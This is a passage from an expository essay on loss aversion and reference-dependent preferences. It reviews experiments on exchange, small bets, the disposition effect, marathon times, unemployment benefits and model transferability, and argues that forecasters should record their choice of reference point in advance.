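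Ori Heffetz suggested in 2018 that people may need time to absorb the probabilities they face. He had subjects roll a die 18 times to experience a one-in-six chance before they chose, and the predicted effect on trading then appeared. The same procedure did not have a similar effect in an experiment on effort.

### How common is loss aversion?

The tests with mugs and pens also assumed that everyone is loss averse. For someone who weighs gains more than losses, the expectations model predicts the opposite response to a change in the chances, so responses can cancel out in an average. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, therefore measured how each subject weighed gains and losses before running experiments on exchange and effort. They found large differences between people and evidence against universal loss aversion. Subjects'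 responses to the treatments also varied with these attitudes, in ways consistent with expectations-based reference points.

Goette, Graeber and colleagues reported such differences in an earlier version of the work, *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, in an experiment and again in an exact replication. The measurements came before the treatments, so this is much better evidence than choosing a reference point to fit the results. Campos-Mercade and colleagues think the differences help explain why earlier tests disagreed. The evidence supports the expectations rule, but it also implies that loss aversion doesn't describe everyone.

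Gal and Rucker argue that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains, and that the difference depends on context. Rees-Jones and Wang cite work by Chapman and colleagues, who argue that people who weigh gains more than losses may be as common as those who do the opposite. A 2020 meta-analysis of loss aversion by Brown and colleagues covers 607 empirical applications, but an average λ from such studies, whatever its size, cannot show that any particular person is loss averse.

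Measuring individuals' loss aversion can still be useful. Fehr and Goette measured it among bicycle messengers in a separate experiment. When the messengers' rate of pay rose, they worked more shifts but earned less in each, and the measured loss aversion predicted the drop in earnings per shift.

### Small bets

Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone refuses this bet at every level of wealth and follows expected utility theory, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. To explain the first refusal, utility would have to flatten so fast over small amounts that large gains would be worth almost nothing. Loss aversion avoids this absurdity. A person refuses any even bet whose gain is less than twice its loss, whether the loss is $1 or $1,000, if the reference point is current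 wealth, λ is 2, and only gain-loss utility counts.

The explanation is useful, but O'Donoghue and Sprenger do not count the refusals as "true tests" of the theory, because theorists developed reference-dependent preferences partly to explain choices like these.

Inertia may also play a part, because refusing a bet usually means doing nothing. Gal and Rucker review studies in which people must choose between a sure $0 and an even chance of winning or losing, say, $10. People show little loss aversion in these studies unless the stakes are large. This is a problem for prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains at small stakes too. But, as Collins notes, ordinary risk aversion cannot easily explain why people turn down favourable bets of several hundred dollars, so loss aversion remains a possible explanation for those refusals.

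### Selling winning shares early

Small investors tend to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep those that have fallen. This pattern, known as the disposition effect, can arise without loss aversion, which people often cite as its cause.

Suppose an investor feels a gain or loss only on selling, weighs the two equally, and discounts next year's feelings by 10%. The investor has one share up by 100 and another down by 100, and must sell one this year and the other next year. Selling the winner first gives 100 now and −90 later, a total of 10. Selling the loser first gives −100 now and 90 later, a total of −10. The investor therefore sells the winner first. If losses weighed twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the difference between the two plans would grow from 20 to 30, but the investor would still sell the winner first.

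Diminishing sensitivity is another explanation, because it can make an investor prefer a sure gain today to an uncertain gain later, but an uncertain loss later to a sure loss today. Both explanations use the purchase price as the reference point. Gal and Rucker mention a third explanation, which doesn't require reference-dependent preferences. Some investors may believe that shares that have risen will fall back and that shares that have fallen will recover.

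The same question arises with home sales. Genesove and Mayer studied the Boston condominium market in the 1990s, when prices had moved so much that owners of similar homes had paid very different amounts for them. Sellers who faced a loss relative to their purchase price set higher asking prices, waited longer to sell and eventually sold for more. Genesove and Mayer attributed this to loss aversion. O'Donoghue and Sprenger think that discounting or diminishing sensitivity, combined with feelings that come at the time of sale, may explain this behavior better.

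### Finishing times

Allen and colleagues examined almost 9.8 million marathon finishing times from 1970 to 2013. In the three minutes before the four-hour mark, 300,324 runners finished, compared with 212,477 in the next three minutes. They also found significant clustering around most other ten-minute marks.

Loss aversion predicts that finishing times will cluster around round numbers if runners take those numbers as their reference points. With an η of 1 and a λ of 3, a minute saved is worth twice as much to a runner who is slower than the target as to one who is already faster. Runners of somewhat different abilities will therefore push only until they just beat the target. This is a sharper test than the small bets because anyone can list the round numbers before a race, and finishing times could easily have shown no clustering around them.

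The clustering is good evidence that round numbers matter to runners, but weaker evidence of loss aversion. A runner may enjoy being able to say "under four hours", which would be a reward for beating a round time rather than a greater weight on losses. Pacemakers in some races may also aim for round times, or other events may use them as entry standards. More generally, Rees-Jones and Wang point out that clustering can show precisely where a reference point lies, but that the inference depends on assumptions about loss aversion that some researchers reject.

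Tax returns avoid some of these difficulties, since few people boast about a balance of zero. Alex Rees-Jones found that American returns from 1979 to 1990 clustered near zero balance due. He estimated that people found, on average, $34 more in tax reductions when they owed money than when they were due a refund.

### Risk or complexity?

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) questions whether these patterns reflect feelings about gains and losses at all. Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. A lottery paid the contents of one box picked at random, while a "mirror" paid the average of all 100 boxes for certain. If 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, the mirror pays $22.50, so anyone who values it at less is making a mistake.

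To measure loss aversion, Oprea asked how large a gain people would need to accept an even chance of losing $10. In the mirror version, half the boxes contain a loss of $10 and half contain the gain, and the mirror pays the average of the boxes for certain. If the gain is $16, the mirror pays $3, and anyone who prefers nothing gives up $3. People still demanded too large a gain, even though they could not lose money at the point where they had to decide. They also overvalued mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued mirrors of likely ones, as people do with lotteries. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payouts. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory consists of mistakes people make because the options are hard to value.

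In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues attributed Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median value of a mirror was what it would actually pay, while the median value of a lottery followed prospect theory. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's subjects valued a clearly worse option above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. People who answer carelessly tend to pick values near the middle of the scale, which makes them overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones.

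Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Even among subjects who made no errors on them, the mean values of mirrors deviated from the true payout in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three quarters of all deviations. Both sides' figures can be right, because most people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly while a minority made errors that mostly went in one direction. Careless answers near the middle of the scale could explain part of that pattern.

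Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that the patterns can appear without risk but argued that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based their value function on general principles of perception and never claimed that the resulting choices were rational. Oprea himself, in *Reply to Data Colada*, denied that he was rejecting prospect theory in favour of complexity. But Wakker's defence makes the theory harder to test with mirrors. When George Wu ran an experiment with clearer instructions and the pattern did not appear for mirrors, Wakker concluded that Wu had not found the right conditions.

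The largest test so far suggests that risky and riskless choices really do differ. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and prominently reminded some of them that a task involved no risk. When subjects were not confused, caution over small stakes remained strong in risky tasks but became much weaker in riskless ones. Confusion therefore seems to explain much of the resemblance between risky and riskless choices. But Bernheim and colleagues do not conclude that the risky choices reveal what people really want, because checks on whether subjects understood a task missed many plain mistakes in the riskless tasks.

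## Using reference dependence to forecast behaviour

To forecast a choice, a modeller has to fix the reference point before seeing any behaviour that might reveal it. Two modellers who use the same version of prospect theory, with the same parameter values, can make opposite forecasts from the same facts if they choose different reference points.

### One bonus, two forecasts

Suppose an employee expected a bonus of 1,000 and receives 600. The employer offers to let the employee stake the 600 on a fair coin toss that pays either 200 or 1,000. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 times x^0.88. For simplicity, assume that the employee treats the two sides of the coin as equally likely.

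| Reference point | Value of keeping 600 | Value of the gamble | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (what the employee had before the bonus) | 278 | 271 | Keep the 600 |
| 600 (what the employee has now) | 0 | −122 | Keep the 600 |
| 1,000 (what the employee expected) | −439 | −404 | Gamble |

All three reference points are reasonable. As with Kahneman and Tversky's businessman, a modeller can explain either choice afterwards by saying that the employee had or had not adapted.

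The forecast changes at a reference point of about 866. An employee who has come to terms with a third of the 400 shortfall is therefore forecast to keep the money, while one who has come to terms with a quarter of it is forecast to gamble. A questionnaire probably could not reliably distinguish between these two employees.

A better measurement of loss aversion would not settle the forecast either. From a reference point of 0 there are no losses, and from 1,000 there are no gains, so λ does not affect the forecast in either case. From 600, the forecast is that people refuse the gamble if their λ is above 1 and accept it if their λ is below 1.

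The same difficulty arises with loss-framed pay, where an employer pays a bonus, say 1,000, in advance and takes it back from workers who miss a target. If the reference point is what workers currently hold, the bonus is worth 437 to a worker who has yet to earn it and 982 to one who stands to lose it, so paying in advance should increase effort. If the reference point is what workers expect to end up with, paying in advance should make no difference unless it changes their expectations. An employer therefore can't predict whether the scheme will work just from knowing that losses weigh more than gains.

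### A test on new data

Researchers can make a fairer test by estimating a model in one situation and applying it unchanged to another. DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, did this with unemployment benefits in Hungary. Before November 2005, unemployed people received a constant benefit for 270 days and then a lower assistance payment. A reform then raised the benefit for the first 90 days and lowered it for the next 180, while the 270-day total and the later assistance stayed about the same.

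In a simple standard model, people still unemployed after day 270 consider only what lies ahead. Since that was the same under both systems, they should find jobs at the same rate. But if the reference point is recent income, people under the old system felt a larger loss at day 270, because their benefit had been higher until then. They should have searched harder just before and just after that day, and the difference should have faded as they got used to having less. Job-finding rates followed this pattern and converged after a couple of months.

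The standard model can fit the data better if jobseekers differ, since those who find work easily leave unemployment first. DellaVigna and colleagues therefore fitted several models to 70 job-finding rates, each covering a 15-day period under the old or the new system. A standard model with three types of jobseeker and seven parameters had a misfit of 227.5 (lower is better), while a reference-dependent model with one type and five parameters had a misfit of 183.7. The reference point in that model was a person's average income over roughly the previous five and a half months. The model fitted poorly when the reference point was instead the person's last wage or the income they had expected one period earlier.

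The researchers chose the parameters using data from both before and after the reform, so these figures are not forecasts. One version of the standard model fitted even better, with a misfit of 155.6. In that version, jobseekers differed in how strongly they responded to incentives, and the fit required some to respond so strongly that a 10% rise in assistance would have made them stop searching.

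DellaVigna and colleagues then applied the estimated models to an earlier period, when the assistance payment lasted 180 days instead of 90. The misfit was 53.3 for the reference-dependent model, 81.1 for the standard model with three types, and 111.3 for the version that had previously fitted best. The ranking was the same for a group of workers with lower wages, whose benefits had followed a different path.

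These tests on new data are some of the best evidence that reference dependence can help with forecasting. They are weaker evidence about which reference point to use, because they did not include a model based on expectations. The case for recent income over expectations depends on how well each model fitted the original data.

A later survey partly tests the reference-dependent model. For *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers*, DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues asked 6,349 benefit recipients in Germany about their job search twice a week for four months. Recipients put more effort into searching as the end of their benefits approached and less afterwards, as the model predicts. But the answers also fit a model in which searching becomes harder or easier the longer a person is unemployed.

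### Do the model and its estimates carry over?

A forecaster usually has to borrow estimates from another setting. O'Donoghue and Sprenger doubt that this is as easy as it looks. The modeller must choose the bracket and the reference point again for each setting, and even if the model carries over, a person's preferences may not be stable. They note that relatively little research tests whether risk preferences estimated in one setting, for example from insurance choices, can predict how the same people invest.

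Estimates of λ are particularly easy to misuse because a forecaster who uses one must also use the formula it was estimated with. The Hungarian study's estimate was about 4.5, twice the 2.25 in the bonus example, but the two aren't directly comparable. The bonus example counts only gains and losses, while the Hungarian model uses Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, which also includes ordinary utility. Unemployed people in that model are always below their reference point, so the estimate mostly reflects how much losses matter overall.

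The drop in accuracy from using borrowed estimates can be measured. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) uses an experiment in which 179 people in Zurich stated the sure amount they considered as good as each of 25 lotteries. For a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs, for example, the average answer was about 15 francs. Einsiedler scored each theory by its completeness, which is its improvement over a naive guess as a share of the largest possible improvement. The naive guess, halfway between a lottery's two prizes, had an average squared error of 133.7, and the lowest achievable error was 61.7. Prospect theory had an error of 63.7 when fitted to other people in the same experiment, so its completeness was (133.7 − 63.7)/(133.7 − 61.7), or 0.97.

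| Theory | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with parameters from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 |

With borrowed parameters, prospect theory loses a third of its completeness, and its lead over expected utility shrinks from 0.36 to 0.12. With parameters drawn at random from the range researchers consider possible, it predicts worse than the naive guess. The result with borrowed parameters is the most relevant to a forecaster with no data from the new setting.

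### Accuracy and flexibility

A model may fit data well only because it can fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed measuring this flexibility by generating many artificial patterns of behaviour that obey a few basic rules, such as people preferring more money to less, and seeing how closely the model can match them. The model's restrictiveness is its average error on these patterns divided by the error of a simple baseline. It ranges from 0, for a model that matches every pattern, to 1, for a model that does no better than the baseline. Prospect theory with three parameters fitted real answers about lotteries almost perfectly, but it also fitted the artificial ones quite well.

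Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extended the comparison to AI systems, using data on real behaviour from the same Zurich lotteries. Some of the systems were tabular foundation models, which are trained on many synthetic tables to make predictions from a new one. Another, an agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote and ran its own prediction code.

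| Method | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|
| Prospect theory, two parameters | 0.584 |
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 0.123 |
| Language-model agent | 0.025 |
| Tabular foundation models | 0.014–0.015 |

All of these methods predicted the real answers about equally well. The success of two-parameter prospect theory is much more informative, because it would have failed on most patterns, while the AI systems could have matched almost any. When given the real data, the agent chose formulas from the same family as prospect theory every time. However, the experiment's data are public, so the language model may have seen them in training.

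Choice-prediction contests guard against overfitting by testing behavioural models and machine-learning systems on problems they have not seen. But Einsiedler points out that accuracy on unseen problems does not by itself show whether a theory is precise or permissive, because competitors still fit their parameters to similar data.

A theory's structure matters more when the new problems differ from those used to fit it. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) collected answers about lotteries from 44 groups of subjects. When they trained and tested each method within one group, a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, beat prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups, though prospect theory's error was only 6% larger on average. They then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the smallest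 error any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the second group. In the middle 90% of cases, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so prospect theory was much less likely to fail badly. Its advantage disappeared when both groups had faced the same lotteries, so it seems to come from handling unfamiliar lotteries rather than unfamiliar people.

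None of these results helps much with the bonus example. The Zurich lotteries involved only gains, and Andrews and colleagues used a version of prospect theory without a loss-aversion parameter. In every case the modellers set the reference point at zero, which is natural when a subject has just been offered a lottery. The results support prospect theory's account of how people respond to prizes and probabilities, but the studies did not test whether a forecaster can find the reference point when there are several candidates.

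### A dispute over travel choices

Travel researchers have argued over whether prospect theory belongs in their field. In 2010, Harry Timmermans concluded that it lacked the rigour and scope to explain how households organise their activities and travel, and called such uses "an attempt to apply the theory in the wrong contexts". Evert Jan van de Kaa (2012) checked the evidence for this conclusion in *An analysis of Timmermans' critique of Prospect Theory*. Timmermans had cited one study as showing that the later, cumulative version of prospect theory never outperformed its rivals, but the researchers who conducted it had stated that they did not estimate that version. Van de Kaa also pointed to reviews in which prospect theory described travel choices well.

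In a rejoinder that van de Kaa quotes, Timmermans called the criticisms personal opinions and again questioned whether routine choices of route and departure time meet the theory's assumptions. Van de Kaa accepted that the original conclusion was not necessarily wrong but maintained that the arguments for it were invalid.

Van de Kaa seems to have the stronger argument about the evidence. But he concludes that an extended prospect theory could probably explain and predict travel choices in general, and this conclusion depends on reading the theory broadly, as a family of models in which the reference point can vary with the person and the setting. A commuter might compare today's journey with the usual one, with the time shown on a road sign, or with the time needed to reach work punctually. The theory cannot predict tomorrow's journey until someone chooses among these reference points.

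### What to write down beforehand

O'Donoghue and Sprenger advise researchers to recognise that choosing a reference point takes judgement, and to check whether their conclusions hold under other choices. Sometimes they do. If the coin in the bonus example paid 0 or 1,000, the employee should keep the 600 under any of the three reference points. However, this forecast does not test reference dependence, because the gamble pays less than 600 on average and an ordinary cautious person would refuse it too.

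Where the candidates disagree, the forecaster should commit to an answer before seeing the result. For the original gamble, offered to a large group of employees who learn of the smaller bonus that same day, the record might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference point, and why | 1,000, because the employer had promised it and employees have had no time to adjust |
| Probability of each candidate | 60% for 1,000, 30% for 600 and 10% for 0 |
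| Bracket | The bonus alone, separate from other income |
| Loss aversion | λ of 2.25 for everyone, with Tversky and Kahneman's value function |
| Forecast without reference dependence | Keep the 600, by a narrow margin |
| Result that would count against the model | Employees who learn of the cut on the day gamble no more often than those who learn of it six months earlier |

The forecaster must also explain what the probabilities mean. A probability of 60% could mean that 60% of employees use 1,000 as their reference point, in which case about 60% should gamble. It could also mean that all employees share one reference point and the forecaster is 60% sure that it is 1,000, in which case either nearly everyone should gamble or nearly everyone should refuse. Einsiedler draws the same distinction for a theory's other parameters, and a theory can score quite differently under the two interpretations.

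Changing the bracket can also reverse the forecast. Suppose an employee unexpectedly receives a tax refund of 400 in the same week and counts it together with the bonus. Keeping the 600 brings the total to 1,000, so the employee should refuse the gamble.

The last row compares two groups because we could learn little from one. The gamble pays 600 on average, so under a standard model employees are almost indifferent, and small differences in taste could lead any number of them to accept. But that model gives no reason for the date of the announcement to matter. If expectations set the reference point, employees who have had time to adjust should gamble less.

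The length of the notice also matters. If employees adjusted at the pace estimated for Hungarian jobseekers, they would need about eight weeks to adjust to a third of the shortfall, the point at which the forecast changes. With only a month's notice, a modeller could therefore blame a failed prediction on slow adjustment. Six months' notice would make that explanation much harder to defend, provided the modeller had written down beforehand that six months is long enough.
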